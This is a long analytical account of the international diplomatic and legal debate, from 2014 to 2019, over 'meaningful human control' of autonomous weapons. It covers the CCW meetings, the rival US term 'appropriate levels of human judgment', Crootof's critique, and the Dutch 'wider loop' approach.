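Article 36 had first published the phrase "meaningful human control" to push the British government beyond Lord Astor's promise of "human control". Thirteen months later, according to Wareham's summary of the legal session, Britain said it was committed to human oversight and meaningful human control over all weapons. If the summary is accurate, Britain adopted Article 36's phrase without having to change its policy. Its officials had said in March that setting a weapon's parameters in advance could count as control, and in May Britain added that the discussions did not concern existing or remotely operated systems.

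The United States kept to its directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its delegation explained that this covered the whole range of human input, from development and testing to the decision to deploy a weapon in particular circumstances. On the last day it objected that "meaningful human control" did not capture that range, an objection the United States developed in later years.

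It also challenged the assumption, behind both vocabularies, that machines make decisions. Machines "do not make decisions", the delegation said, because they only match what their sensors detect against criteria that humans have set. On this view, the people who chose the heat signature for the sensor-fused shell and the officer who chose the area would have made every decision. No decision would take place after launch, so nobody could be "out of the decision-making loop".

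That is a useful warning against thinking that software makes decisions as an officer does. The worry about control remains, however, because a soldier who buries a landmine cannot choose who steps on it, even though the mine makes no decisions either.

Israel's position is harder to determine. Boulanin and Grip write in *Humanitarian arms control* that Israel expressed no position in May, but Wareham records it speaking on the third morning. Israel asked delegates to keep an "open mind" and to assess each system separately. It said a human could restrict a weapon to a certain territory, task or kind of target, and could program it to hold fire and wait for human input when the situation was unclear. Norway thought limits of this sort could ensure meaningful human control, but Israel did not accept a duty to use these methods.

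A weapon designed to refer unclear cases to an operator puts a human back in the loop only when its software detects that something is unclear. If the software mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier and registers a close match, the weapon will not wait for the operator.

Canada had no settled position. It thought existing law was sufficient for now, but offered to help if states found a compelling need for new rules. It also wanted to discuss what meaningful human control meant.

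India and Pakistan both called meaningful human control vague, for different reasons. India neither accepted nor rejected the idea and wanted more discussion. Pakistan wanted a ban and feared that states would adopt the phrase in place of one. *A cautiously optimistic first day* (Fihn, 2014) reports that Article 36 called on the first day for an "explicit prohibition" on weapons that operate without meaningful human control over individual attacks, so it was not offering the phrase as a substitute for a ban. But a government could still endorse meaningful human control without endorsing a prohibition, as Pakistan feared, and Britain was already doing so.

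### Experts on launch, responsibility and broken links

Thilo Marauhn, a German professor of law, told the meeting that the decisive moment for establishing responsibility is "the launching of the attack". The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars that Sharkey chaired, objected that this treats the launch as the final human decision, when the human is in fact handing a later decision to the machine.

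In a case like Heyns's, a commander sends a weapon into a valley at noon to destroy tanks for two hours. At half past one, some farm lorries drive in, and ten minutes later the weapon hits one. Marauhn's rule clearly makes the commander responsible, because the commander launched the attack and had to consider what might enter the valley. The law often holds people responsible for risks they create. But the commander has no opportunity to spare the lorry once it arrives. A rule can therefore secure responsibility for a death without securing control over it. Much of the week's disagreement came from speakers who wanted responsibility hearing others talk about control, or the reverse.

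Two American experts doubted the phrase "meaningful human control". Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, said that requiring such control could call many existing systems into question. Paul Scharre said the phrase implied an idealised world. Programmers were already writing code for unmanned aircraft that had to keep working when an enemy cut the communications link, and he asked whether such an aircraft should fly home, strike fixed targets, switch to surveillance, or defend itself if attacked.

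The human has lost contact in all these cases, so loop terms describe them alike, but they differ in human control. If the aircraft bombs a bridge that an officer chose that morning, a human has selected the target, although nobody can cancel the strike. If it shoots back at whatever fires on it, software selects the target. Scharre was right that no operator could supervise either attack, but that is a reason to decide beforehand what the aircraft may do alone, and a standard of control can apply to that decision.

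The ICRC, which had presented its March meeting to the delegates in *Autonomous weapons* (2014), suggested that states examine weapons that already had autonomy in their critical functions to see how operators exercised meaningful human control over them in practice. It hoped these guns and missiles would show what a new standard should be, whereas Waxman feared that such a standard would condemn them.

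### The wording of the chair's report

On the last afternoon, Simon-Michel circulated a draft of his four-page report. According to the passage on control quoted in Article 36's account, "many interventions stressed that the notion of meaningful human control could be useful" for dealing with "the question of autonomy", while other delegations "stated that this concept requires further study in the context of the CCW".

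The wording is cautious, presenting the notion as useful for discussing autonomy but not as a legal requirement or something weapons must have. "Many interventions" also doesn't necessarily mean many states, since one delegation could intervene several times. Acheson and Wareham nonetheless both wrote that the report reflected an "emerging consensus" around the concept. According to Just Security, Germany had used those words on the last day, but they do not appear in the quoted passage.

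Germany's ambassador, Michael Biontino, summed up the technical session by saying that delegates widely agreed people should always keep "some sort of human control" but had no clear definition of what it should look like.

The final report is document CCW/MSP/2014/3, dated 11 June 2014. Wareham writes that the meeting accepted the draft with "minimal edits". She names two by Simon-Michel, who restored the missing word "informal" to the title and added four countries to the list of participants. Neither edit changed the passage on control. Her September summary of the chair's report gives the draft's two points in almost the same words.

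Delegates did not debate the text because the mandate had made it the chair's responsibility, so no government had agreed to anything in it. In practice, the text affected the agenda, because the phrase now appeared in a CCW document as a topic that states had found useful and wanted to study.

### Why the phrase suited diplomats

Argentina said that definitions and scope were difficult because the weapons did not exist, and that it was therefore of "paramount importance" to concentrate on meaningful human control. Most delegations thought it too early to define lethal autonomous weapons systems. Although they could not agree where automation ended and autonomy began, they could still discuss what a person ought to do in an attack. Austria and Croatia had a different reason for focusing on human control. They said it was already part of humanitarian law, so a state could defend the phrase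 as an existing duty.

Loop terms can also express a duty. Sweden's rule that humans should never be out of the loop is as much an obligation as anything Austria proposed, but it is easier to satisfy. A crew with a veto and half a second to use it is formally still on the loop, and so complies with Sweden's rule, but few people would call that meaningful control. A diplomat who wanted the duty to require more than a nominal chance to intervene had a reason to prefer the newer wording.

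In its account of the meeting, the campaign group Article 36 argued for the phrase "meaningful human control" on the grounds that human control is a question "relevant for all states", while advanced future technology may be accessible to only a few. Governments did not generally take up this argument. The United States, Russia and Britain all said that the talks were about future weapons, and Norway set existing ones aside. The phrase did, however, allow a government that owned automatic weapons to say that they met the standard, as Norway said of some weapons already in use.

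Later observers put more weight on the openness of "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, credit the phrase with a "constructive ambiguity" that helps dialogue, and add that it is easy to understand and avoids the dispute over autonomy and automation. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, gives the same explanation. Article 36 (2016) wrote that the purpose of the word "meaningful" is to show that the necessary kind of control still needs defining, and that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open.

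The speeches of May 2014 show that "meaningful human control" was ambiguous. Austria used the phrase to identify a breach of the law, Britain to describe its present policy, and Norway to exempt some weapons in service. But no delegation in Wareham's summaries praised the ambiguity, and the two that mentioned it were complaining. Diplomats seldom say they like a term because it is vague, so their silence doesn't refute the explanation that the vagueness appealed to them, though that explanation remains an inference made in hindsight.

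Lobbying also played a part. At Article 36's suggestion, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had made the phrase one of its central messages. It gave its members talking points in March to use with their governments, sent 40 people to Geneva, and held a daily side event that drew more than 100 delegates. Some governments were probably repeating what they had heard from campaigners. Yet the campaign lobbied at least as hard for a ban, and only five states called for one: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. About a dozen delegations took up meaningful human control, even if some only asked what it meant or objected to it. Lobbying explains how the phrase reached the delegates, but the difference in response suggests that they found it easier to accept than a ban, which would have required them to give something up.

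### Heyns's new wording and the decision to continue

Heyns attended in a personal capacity. His 2013 report had relied on loop terms, but at the ICRC's meeting in March he had called for meaningful human control. In May he called it a "useful starting concept for the stage of debate we are at". The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate* quotes his 21 May e-mail to the association, which said that there had been much interest in ensuring "that humans retain meaningful human control over each attack", and that the concept, along with others, needed further development. His phrase "each attack" was close to Article 36's original "individual attacks", which most delegations had dropped.

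Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told the same publication that the emphasis on meaningful human control was a step towards bringing autonomous weapons under the CCW. A US official answered by e-mail, "It is premature to consider where the discussions may be leading." The official had a point, since the meeting had produced a chair's summary and a phrase that delegations interpreted differently. Some of the most heavily armed states had also said little. China did not make an opening statement, and both China and Russia put off saying whether the talks should continue.

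Boulanin and Grip report that when the CCW states met again in November 2014, Russia doubted "the wisdom of continuing the discussion work on this topic". India repeated that there was no consensus on key terms, while the Netherlands wanted to explore meaningful human control in relation to targeting. The states agreed to meet informally again from 13 to 17 April 2015. Their decision, which Reaching Critical Will reproduces, again refers to "emerging technologies" and does not mention human control.

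The phrase was more common by the time they reconvened. Human Rights Watch (2015), a campaigner on the issue, counted nearly two-thirds of government statements on the first day as citing the need for meaningful human control, but it did not test what each government meant by the phrase. Heyns went further than he had a year before. According to Arms Control Association's *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015), he welcomed "an emerging consensus" that meaningful human control could serve as a guide to which forms of autonomous weapon were acceptable.

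## The dispute over what meaningful human control requires, 2015–2019

*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum for delegates by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and its partners at Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), counted at least nine states that mentioned human control in their posted statements from the 2014 CCW meeting and at least 27 that did so in 2015. The memorandum acknowledged that states would still have to agree on a "clear and shared definition" before "meaningful human control" could serve as a standard. *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), written for Just Security by two people who attended the April 2016 meeting, described human control as one of four issues that were as open then as in 2014.

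### Three readings of one phrase

*A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) describes three imaginary states that all support the phrase. Rebecca Crootof, then a lecturer at Yale Law School, published the article in the *Temple International and Comparative Law Journal*.

- **State X** requires informed human approval of each possible action of the weapon, which keeps a human "in the loop".
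- **State Y** requires only that an operator can oversee the weapon and veto its actions, which puts a human "on the loop".
- **State Z** thinks the original programming is control enough, which leaves humans "off the loop", Crootof's term for out of the loop.

Three states with different rules for a ship's gun could all sign a treaty requiring meaningful human control over it without changing what they do. State X might forbid the crew to leave the gun in automatic mode, State Y might allow that mode as long as the crew could stop the gun, and State Z might allow it with nobody at the console.

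The three old categories, in, on and out of the loop, have reappeared within "meaningful human control", the phrase Article 36 offered in their place. States are now worse off in one respect, because they discover that they disagree only when someone drafts the details. They would have noticed almost immediately if they had used the loop terms.

The match is imperfect because State X requires *informed* approval. A sailor who presses a button when a lamp lights up is in the loop but would fail State X's test. States Y and Z, as Crootof describes them, add no such requirement.

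Crootof linked two of the readings to real speakers. The example for State X is Thomas Nash of Article 36, who in May 2014 asked for "deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings, over individual attacks". His demand is looser than requiring human approval of every action, because Article 36 accepts that one attack can hit several objects. For State Z, Crootof cited a blog post according to which an American delegate had implied that people would control autonomous weapons because people program them. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits what the American delegation said that week about machines making no decisions.

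The disagreement continued in 2019. According to the chair's summary, an addendum to the UN's *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), several delegations thought human control depended on being able to intervene once a weapon was active. Others answered that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene. Delegations also disagreed about whether anyone needs to supervise a weapon while it operates.

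### Crootof's defence of a vague rule

Crootof wanted states to keep the phrase "meaningful human control". States often agree on a vague principle first and work out its content later, as they did with the right to life. The law of weapons contains similarly vague rules, such as the ban on weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate". Crootof gave the example of anti-personnel landmines. Campaigners said this rule already forbade them, while the United States said that mines able to destroy or deactivate themselves were lawful.

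That example is less encouraging than it looks, because the vague rule did not settle the argument about mines. Many states settled it for themselves by joining a separate treaty that specifically bans anti-personnel mines, but the United States did not join.

Crootof argued that no interpretation of meaningful human control should weaken the existing duties to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. This limit is the "floor" in the paper's title. For example, a commander might be able to destroy a target with either a precision-guided missile or a bomber and its crew. The bomber may keep a person closer to the attack, but the missile may need less explosive and endanger fewer people on both sides. In Crootof's view, a definition that forced the commander to send the bomber would wrongly put human control ahead of reducing harm.

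The floor rules out definitions that are too strict. It does much less to exclude lax ones, since State Z can say that it also obeys the law on distinction and proportionality.

### What the lists of elements add

By 2016 several bodies had tried to say what control consists of. Article 36 gave its own list in a background paper for that year's CCW meeting:

- Technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that its users can understand how it works.
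- Accurate information that tells the user what the attack is meant to achieve, how the weapon behaves and what surroundings it will operate in.
- A person who judges and acts at the right time, with "a potential for timely intervention" afterwards.
- Accountability, which should reach the people who produce and maintain the weapon as well as the commander.

Article 36's April 2013 list had covered information, action and accountability. It later added technology and the chance to intervene, which it thought might be necessary for a weapon that operates over a longer period.

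Crootof compared this list with three others. The last column below applies each list to a sensor-fused shell that an officer fires at tanks in an empty desert. The entries in that column are inferences, because none of the lists mentions this case.

| List | What people must know, decide or arrange beforehand | Power to stop the attack | The shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control, 2014 | Full awareness of the target area; active thought about the target and the likely harm, with time to deliberate | Always required, and it must be rapid | Fails |
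| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Informed, conscious decisions; enough information to ensure the action is lawful; a tested weapon and trained operators | Not listed | Can pass |
| Article 36, 2016 | Predictable technology, accurate information, timely judgment, accountability | A "potential for timely intervention" | Probably passes |
| ICRC, 2016 | Strict limits on the task, targets, surroundings, area and time | Room for oversight, and deactivation "if need be" | Probably passes |

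The shell fails the first list because nobody can recall it once fired, and every bullet fails for the same reason. Horowitz and Scharre made this objection themselves, remarking that people have fought without a perfect view of the target area since at least the catapult. Amoroso and Tamburrini generalised the objection in their 2019 paper for the same committee, writing that a single formula for every weapon and every use is generally too permissive or too restrictive.

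Crootof expected the lists to move the dispute from "meaningful" to words such as "informed" and "sufficient". She was right, but the new dispute is easier than the one over "meaningful", which can last for years. Governments arguing about whether an officer had enough information will soon be discussing how large the area was, how long the weapon searched it and what else was there.

### Article 36's reply, and the size of an attack

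Article 36 argued that critics who complained that "meaningful" was undefined had missed the point, because it had always offered the phrase as a way of "structuring a productive debate", not as the conclusion to one.

This answers Crootof's objection as long as the phrase is only a heading for discussion, which can be vague. But Article 36 also wanted to ban weapons that operate without such control, and the phrase needs some content if it is to be the test for whether a weapon is illegal.

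The 2016 paper's better argument concerns the word "attack". Humanitarian law requires the people who "plan or decide upon an attack" to check the target, weigh the expected harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if circumstances change. They must do this for each attack, but the law does not define how large or how long one attack can be.

A commander who sends a weapon against ten armoured vehicles in one field knows what else is in the field, and a single judgment can reasonably cover all ten. But the vehicles might instead be spread over a whole district, with the weapon hunting them for a week. If this still counts as one attack, the commander can meet the duty to judge it by making one judgment at the start, with little idea of what will be near the ninth vehicle days later. Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would broaden the idea of an attack in this way until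 the legal judgment meant very little. Requiring meaningful control over each attack was meant to keep attacks to smaller areas and shorter times.

Loop terms cannot express this problem, because the commander's place in the loop is the same whether the area is a field or a district. The problem also explains why the words "over individual attacks" mattered so much to Article 36, even though most governments had dropped them. The paper does not say how large the area can be. It asks when the commander's understanding becomes too limited and concedes that the law alone gives no answer.

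### Human Rights Watch's argument from existing law

Human Rights Watch and its Harvard partners defined meaningful human control as control over the selection and engagement of targets, the functions the ICRC calls critical. They wanted this control over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". They used their 2016 memorandum mainly to argue, from existing law, that it should be a legal duty.

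They wrote that disarmament treaties already prohibit several weapons that lack human control, and that other branches of law make control a condition of liability or require people to control things that might do harm. They also cited a 2015 comment by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the African human rights charter. In it, the Commission states that any machine autonomy in choosing human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control".

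The African comment shows that the phrase had spread beyond Geneva, though the Commission adopted it without defining it. The argument from liability is weaker, because a law that holds people responsible for what they control doesn't require them to control everything they use. The disarmament treaties are more useful precedents because they forbid certain weapons outright.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC also claimed that a duty of control would close the "accountability gap". A court can hold a commander liable for an unlawful shot if the commander chose when the weapon fired on the target, but if the weapon fires on its own, the commander can say that nobody could have prevented the shot.

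Crootof disagreed. International criminal law generally punishes only wilful acts. A well-informed commander may deploy a well-tested weapon that behaves unpredictably and kills civilians. The court would know who was in charge but would still have to acquit, because nobody intended the deaths. Crootof proposed making states pay for such deaths through "war torts".

The memorandum's partial answer is to make it a crime to use any weapon without meaningful control, whether or not the weapon does harm. This would make the reckless commander criminally liable, but not Crootof's careful one, who had control by any ordinary standard and was unlucky.

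### The American case for "judgment"

The United States had objected to the phrase since 2014. It explained its objection most fully in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts. The paper defends the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and, in one heading, calls the focus on human control "misplaced".

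The first argument is that control and judgment are different. An operator might have meaningful control over every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, if they only press a button by reflex to approve the strikes the weapon recommends. The United States used this operator to show that control was not enough, and the example is much like the sailor Article 36 described in 2013 to show the same about being in the loop.

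But Article 36 had never counted the sailor as having meaningful control. Its 2016 paper gives a person pressing a button as the standard example of someone who lacks it. The two sides agree about the sailor but disagree about what to call the thing that is missing. The American paper reaches its conclusion by treating control as the mechanical operation of switches and levers, and much of its later argument is about operating weapons "manually", which none of the lists in the table requires.

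The second argument is that automation can serve human intentions better than manual control. The US Air Force has a system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot has less control for a few seconds but is much more likely to get the intended outcome. The paper makes a similar claim for missiles that home in on a target and for the SMArt 155, one of the shells Article 36 had used as its example in 2013.

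The aircraft is good evidence that more manual control is not always better, but it is a poor guide to targeting. No pilot wants to fly into a hillside, so the system never needs to infer the pilot's intent. Whether a commander would want to hit a particular lorry depends on facts that the weapon may not have.

The United States also argued that humanitarian law has never sought control for its own sake. Control helps soldiers obey the rules on distinction and proportionality, but "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". The United States said new standards would soon be out of date, so states should instead share good practice and review their weapons carefully. In a further paper, the United States (2019) called existing law a "comprehensive framework" for autonomy in weapons.

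Campaigners replied that judgment is of little use to someone who cannot act on it. Article 36 reasoned that because the law requires people to judge each attack and cancel it when necessary, they need some form of control to carry out their decisions. In a case from the American paper that supports this, a commander authorises an attack, but the two sides agree a ceasefire before the weapon strikes. The United States counts that strike as an "unintended engagement". To prevent such failures, its directive requires weapons to finish within the time the commander intended, or else to stop or request more input from the operator, which amounts to a kind of control.

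Article 36 also preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because "meaningful" is general and does not change with each context. The United States saw the flexibility of "appropriate" as its advantage. It expected that as engineers improved autonomous functions, using them would be more appropriate than manual control in more situations. Under this standard, the human involvement that a state considers appropriate can fall with every improvement in the technology, the drift that Article 36 had warned against in 2013.

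### Which states sided with the United States

Accounts of 2019 show more opposition to the term "human control" than adoption of "human judgment". In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, written for a Stockholm peace research institute, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin name Australia and the United States as the main critics of the term "control". Australia presented its own "system of control", covering a weapon's design, development, training and use, rather than adopting the American phrase "human judgment".

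Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, reported from the August session that the United States objected to every reference to human control, and that France, Russia and Britain were the most vocal in joining it. Acheson writes as a campaigner. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe Britain more mildly, as one of the states that suggested other terms "in the spirit of compromise", including human involvement, human authority and human supervision. France's position was odd, because its armed forces minister had said that year that the country would not let a machine escape "any form of human control".

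Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried to get the term back into the text. A majority of states were still using it.

### Touchpoints across a weapon's life

The experts' group had meanwhile made "human-machine interaction" a topic for 2018. It did so in the conclusions of its 2017 session, which Wareham calls the most heavily negotiated part of the session's report. "Human-machine interaction" is a broader term that covers every reading of control, as well as interactions that do not involve control.

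Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the UN Group of Governmental Experts, divided the subject into "touch points", the stages at which people affect what a weapon does. The *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists six, numbered from zero. The second column of the table applies them to the ship's gun.

| Touchpoint | What people do about the gun |
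|---|---|
| 0. Political direction | A minister decides that the navy may have a gun that fires by itself |
| 1. Research and development | Engineers choose which radar readings count as a missile and build an override |
| 2. Testing, evaluation and certification | Testers check that helicopters do not match, and lawyers review the gun |
| 3. Deployment, training, command and control | The navy trains the crew, and the captain decides when to use automatic mode |
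| 4. Use and abort | The crew orders the shot, can stop it, or can do neither |
| 5. Assessment after use | Investigators find out what the gun hit and why |

All three loop positions belong in one row, touchpoint 4. The other rows cover what Heyns had called the wider loop in more detail than he did, and they add a stage after the attack.

All six are worth examining because a crew can use an override only if an engineer installed one, and can use it well only with training. The United States told the group that better training could prevent mistakes like the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft.

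However, control at one stage cannot replace control at another. If farm lorries drive into the valley where Heyns's commander has sent a weapon against tanks, no tester or minister could have known about them. Careful work at the early stages may make the weapon less likely to mistake a lorry for a tank, but only someone at touchpoint 4 can call off the attack. A state could show that people are involved at five of the six stages and still have nobody at touchpoint 4 when the lorries appear.

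According to Gill's summary, some delegations said that spreading control over the stages did not dilute responsibility, because accountability applied at every stage. But Heyns had told the ICRC's 2014 meeting that if everyone is responsible, no one is. The agreed text is also weak on the stage that matters most to campaigners. It states that people must keep responsibility for the use of force, then adds, "To the extent possible or feasible, this could extend to intervention" in a weapon's operation.

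In August 2018 Britain contributed a paper called *Human Machine Touchpoints*, which gave its "perspective on human control over weapon development and targeting cycles". The title presents development, as well as targeting, as a stage at which people exercise control, much as British officials in 2014 had counted parameters set in advance as a form of control. It also uses the term "human control", to which Britain was objecting a year later, if Acheson is right. In a letter about a later British paper, Article 36 and others complained that this approach could put too much weight on research and development.

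A presentation to the group in 2018 supplied some of the detail that Article 36 had asked for in 2013. It described an anti-tank artillery weapon, evidently a sensor-fused munition, whose user controls only the choice of target area. Each of its two submunitions can scan a circle 200 metres across, or about three hectares, and nobody can stop them after release. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. The presenter argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than an ordinary explosive warhead. These details showed the extent of human control more concretely than the adjectives under debate, though the summary omits how long the sensors search.

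Gill sorted the terms delegations had used into three columns: four verbs, such as "maintaining" and "ensuring"; six qualifiers, such as "meaningful" and "minimum level of"; and eight nouns, including "control", "judgment" and "supervision". Combining one term from each column gives 192 possible phrases.

According to Human Rights Watch, almost every CCW party that spoke in April 2018 stressed human control. But the term appears in the agreed part of the 2018 report only in descriptions of what some states proposed. One such proposal, from Austria, Brazil and Chile, was to negotiate a treaty ensuring "meaningful human control over critical functions in lethal autonomous weapons systems". The treaty would abolish these weapons if they are defined by their lack of meaningful control, as Asaro defined them, but would regulate them under the ICRC's definition.

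### The guiding principles of 2019

In 2018 the group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". In August 2019 it removed the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle. The CCW states adopted the set by consensus that November.

Most of the guiding principles restate points that no state disputed. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States must review new weapons, guard them against hackers and terrorists, assess their risks and avoid describing them as if they were human. Policy should not hamper peaceful technology, and the CCW is an appropriate place to discuss the subject.

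The new principle, (c), covers human-machine interaction. This interaction can "take various forms" and happen at different points in a weapon's life, but it should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with the law. Under the principle, states should consider the operational context and what the weapon can do when deciding how much interaction is necessary.

Crootof's three states could all accept this principle. State X would say that the right form of interaction is approval, State Y a veto, and State Z programming. Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), by Richard Moyes, called the principle useful, but only as a "placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". Moyes noted that even "operational context" could mean something as narrow as the particular attack or as broad as use at sea. The ICRC (2019) welcomed the addition.

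The word "control" occurs once in the eleven principles, in principle (d), under which there should be a responsible chain of "human command and control", the ordinary military term for who gives orders to whom. The principles do not mention meaningful human control, individual attacks, critical functions or "judgment". The United States therefore kept out the term its rivals favoured, but did not get its own preferred term, "judgment", included. Moyes also criticised the omission of human rights law, which matters when police or soldiers use such weapons outside armed conflict.

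Moyes was particularly critical on accountability. A chain of command can make a commander *accountable* for whatever a weapon does, meaning the commander must answer for it. But if the institution has authorised the weapon to roam too widely, the commander may have had no real chance to foresee the result, and so may not be reasonably *responsible* for it. Moyes thought the British and Australian papers pointed towards this outcome by treating the problem as part of a large system of procedures.

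Like the principles, the group's 2019 report dropped "human control" as a standalone term. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that this happened "at the insistence of the US delegation" and that the report refers instead to "elements of control and judgement" within human-machine interaction. According to Acheson, the last meeting ran until 3:08 a.m. Towards the end, the American delegation said it was willing to discuss human control in future.

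### Loop terms in the official reports

The loop vocabulary had almost disappeared from the official record by 2018. It does not occur in the agreed text of the 2018 report, the guiding principles or the chair's summary for 2019. It occurs once in Gill's 2018 summary, where he reported some delegations' view that no single notion could describe the human role across a weapon's whole life, and that states should not look for a "silver bullet" such as "human in the loop".

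They used the old phrase as an example of a mistake. The same reasoning applies equally to "meaningful human control", which is also a single notion. The rule against treating a single notion as a complete solution did not extend to delegations' papers, and in August 2019 the ICRC (2019) circulated one that discusses the strengths and weaknesses of "human-on-the-loop control".

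## Loop terms that stayed in use: the Dutch wider loop and ICRC supervisory control

Most delegations had dropped the loop terms by 2018, but the Netherlands and the ICRC each kept one. The Dutch government used "wider loop" to argue that people can control an autonomous weapon by the way they plan an attack. The ICRC used "human-on-the-loop" for supervision during the attack and listed what a supervisor needs. The two disagreed about whether somebody must be able to stop the weapon.

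### The Dutch advisory report of 2015

In April 2015 the Dutch foreign and defence ministers asked two official advisory bodies, one on international affairs and one on international law, what role meaningful human control could play in the debate. A joint committee led by retired general Marcel Urlings replied that October with *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* (2015).

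The advisers began with the three usual positions, taken from a paper by Scharre and Horowitz. They put the Tomahawk cruise missile "in the loop", and the Patriot and the Goalkeeper, a Phalanx-like gun on Dutch frigates, "on the loop". They put the Harpy and sensor-fused munitions "out of the loop". Only this last group counted as autonomous weapons, because the Dutch definition requires that nobody can stop the attack after launch.

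The ICRC counted supervised weapons as autonomous in 2014, so the Goalkeeper fits its definition but not the Dutch one. Dutch ministers nevertheless told parliament in 2016 that the two definitions were comparable. When members asked for examples of autonomous weapons under sufficient control, the ministers named the Patriot and the Goalkeeper, neither of which fits the Dutch definition.

The advisers then distinguished two loops. The "narrow loop" contains only the selection and engagement of a specific target, which the ICRC calls the critical functions. The "wider loop" is the whole process in which a force sets its objectives, chooses targets and weapons, plans the attack and considers the likely harm to civilians. In this process, people also decide what type of target the weapon may attack, where and for how long. They are therefore outside a Harpy's narrow loop but inside its wider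 one.

The advisers said that anyone judging meaningful human control should look at the wider loop. They regarded such control as a standard that already followed from existing rules and military practice, so they did not think it required new law. They preferred the phrase to the American term, "judgment", arguing that control always includes judgment but the reverse is not always true.

### Whether the phrase came from Heyns

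The Dutch advisers cited a 2015 article by Sean Welsh, a philosopher in New Zealand, for the expression "beyond the wider loop", and Mark Roorda for the targeting process. They cited Heyns's 2013 report for his call for a moratorium and his argument about dignity, but not for "wider loop". They had read Heyns, so the term may still have come from him, directly or through Welsh.

The two versions also differ in content. Heyns's version included the power to deactivate the robot, which the Dutch definition of an autonomous weapon rules out once an attack has begun. The Dutch version added military planning and the assessment after an attack.

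Heyns used the term to describe what people would still do, without claiming that it was enough. Heyns (2017) kept to this use, writing that humans "remain in the wider decision-making loop" but are "psychologically" absent when the weapon fires. According to the advisers, however, he showed some openness to the Dutch reading in April 2015, when he told the CCW that programming a weapon for a defined area and a limited time might be a useful way to understand meaningful human control.

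### A radar hunt in six phases

The advisers based the wider loop on NATO's procedure for choosing and attacking targets. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, describes its six phases. Suppose that a force wants to fly aircraft along a coast where enemy radars guide anti-aircraft missiles:

1. Staff work out what the commander's goal requires, which is that the radars stop working.
2. They identify the radars, confirm that they are lawful targets and look for civilians nearby.
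3. They compare weapons. A missile aimed at fixed coordinates will miss a radar that has moved, but a Harpy can search for it.
4. The commander assigns the Harpy.
5. The unit plans the flight, including the area, the hours and the signals that count as a match, and launches. The Harpy then finds a radar and attacks it.
6. Staff assess what it hit.

Software acts alone only at the end of phase 5. Roorda argued that the law does not require a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians by itself, because the duty falls on the people who decide to use it. He objected that calling a weapon "man out of the loop" neglects that decision. Merel Ekelhof, who had observed the advisory committee's meetings as a doctoral student, made a related complaint in a 2018 ICRC blog post, *Autonomous weapons: Operationalizing meaningful human control*. She wrote that discussions of meaningful human control usually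 cover only the weapon and its operator during use.

Both are right that a diagram of the last few seconds leaves out most of the human work. But NATO's procedure includes a step that the Dutch version makes easy to skip. Roorda distinguishes targets that staff have already studied, such as a particular vehicle at a known place, from targets of an approved type that turn up unexpectedly. Before anyone attacks the second kind, NATO staff must gather more information and obtain approval, a process NATO calls dynamic targeting.

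A Harpy that finds a radar nobody knew about is attacking a target of the second kind. Its software does the extra checking, and no one approves the result. A defender of the wider loop can answer that the commander approved attacks on all such radars in advance. That may be reasonable for radars on an empty coast, but it is much less reasonable for lorries on a road, where the extra information might show that a lorry is carrying refugees.

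Amoroso and Tamburrini classed the Dutch approach as "overly permissive" for this reason. They found it of little help with dynamic targeting and troubling where civilians are nearby.

### Does the wider loop exclude any weapon?

The government adopted the advisers' view in March 2016. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, the foreign and defence ministers accepted that a weapon deployed through this process is under meaningful human control (Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert, 2016). They counted the rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force, as part of the wider loop.

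Several parties in the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, thought this allowed too much. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016) records their questions and the ministers' replies. Labour members asked whether the wider loop was an extra category that made room beyond the usual three. GreenLeft wanted control at least "on the loop". The Socialists asked where meaningful human control ended and requested an example if possible.

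The ministers gave no example. They replied that nobody could draw an exact line because every situation differs, and that a commander who expects circumstances to change in a way that affects the mission will not use the weapon. They also said, in answer to another question, that a person does not always have to be able to intervene during use.

They did reject "fully autonomous weapons", which the advisers had described as "beyond the wider loop". Such a weapon would carry out the whole process itself, from formulating the military objective to choosing the time and place of its own deployment. The advisers could not see why any state would want one. If the wider loop excludes only such weapons, the rule does not require governments to give up any weapon they want.

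The wider loop excludes little by itself, as anti-personnel mines show. Officers decide to protect a position, choose mines, plan the minefield and order soldiers to lay it. They are in the wider loop throughout, although none of them chooses who steps on a mine five years later. The Socialists had raised mines, and the ministers replied that states banned them because of their effects, not because they lacked human control. That may be historically fair, but it doesn't settle whether a mine would pass the Dutch test.

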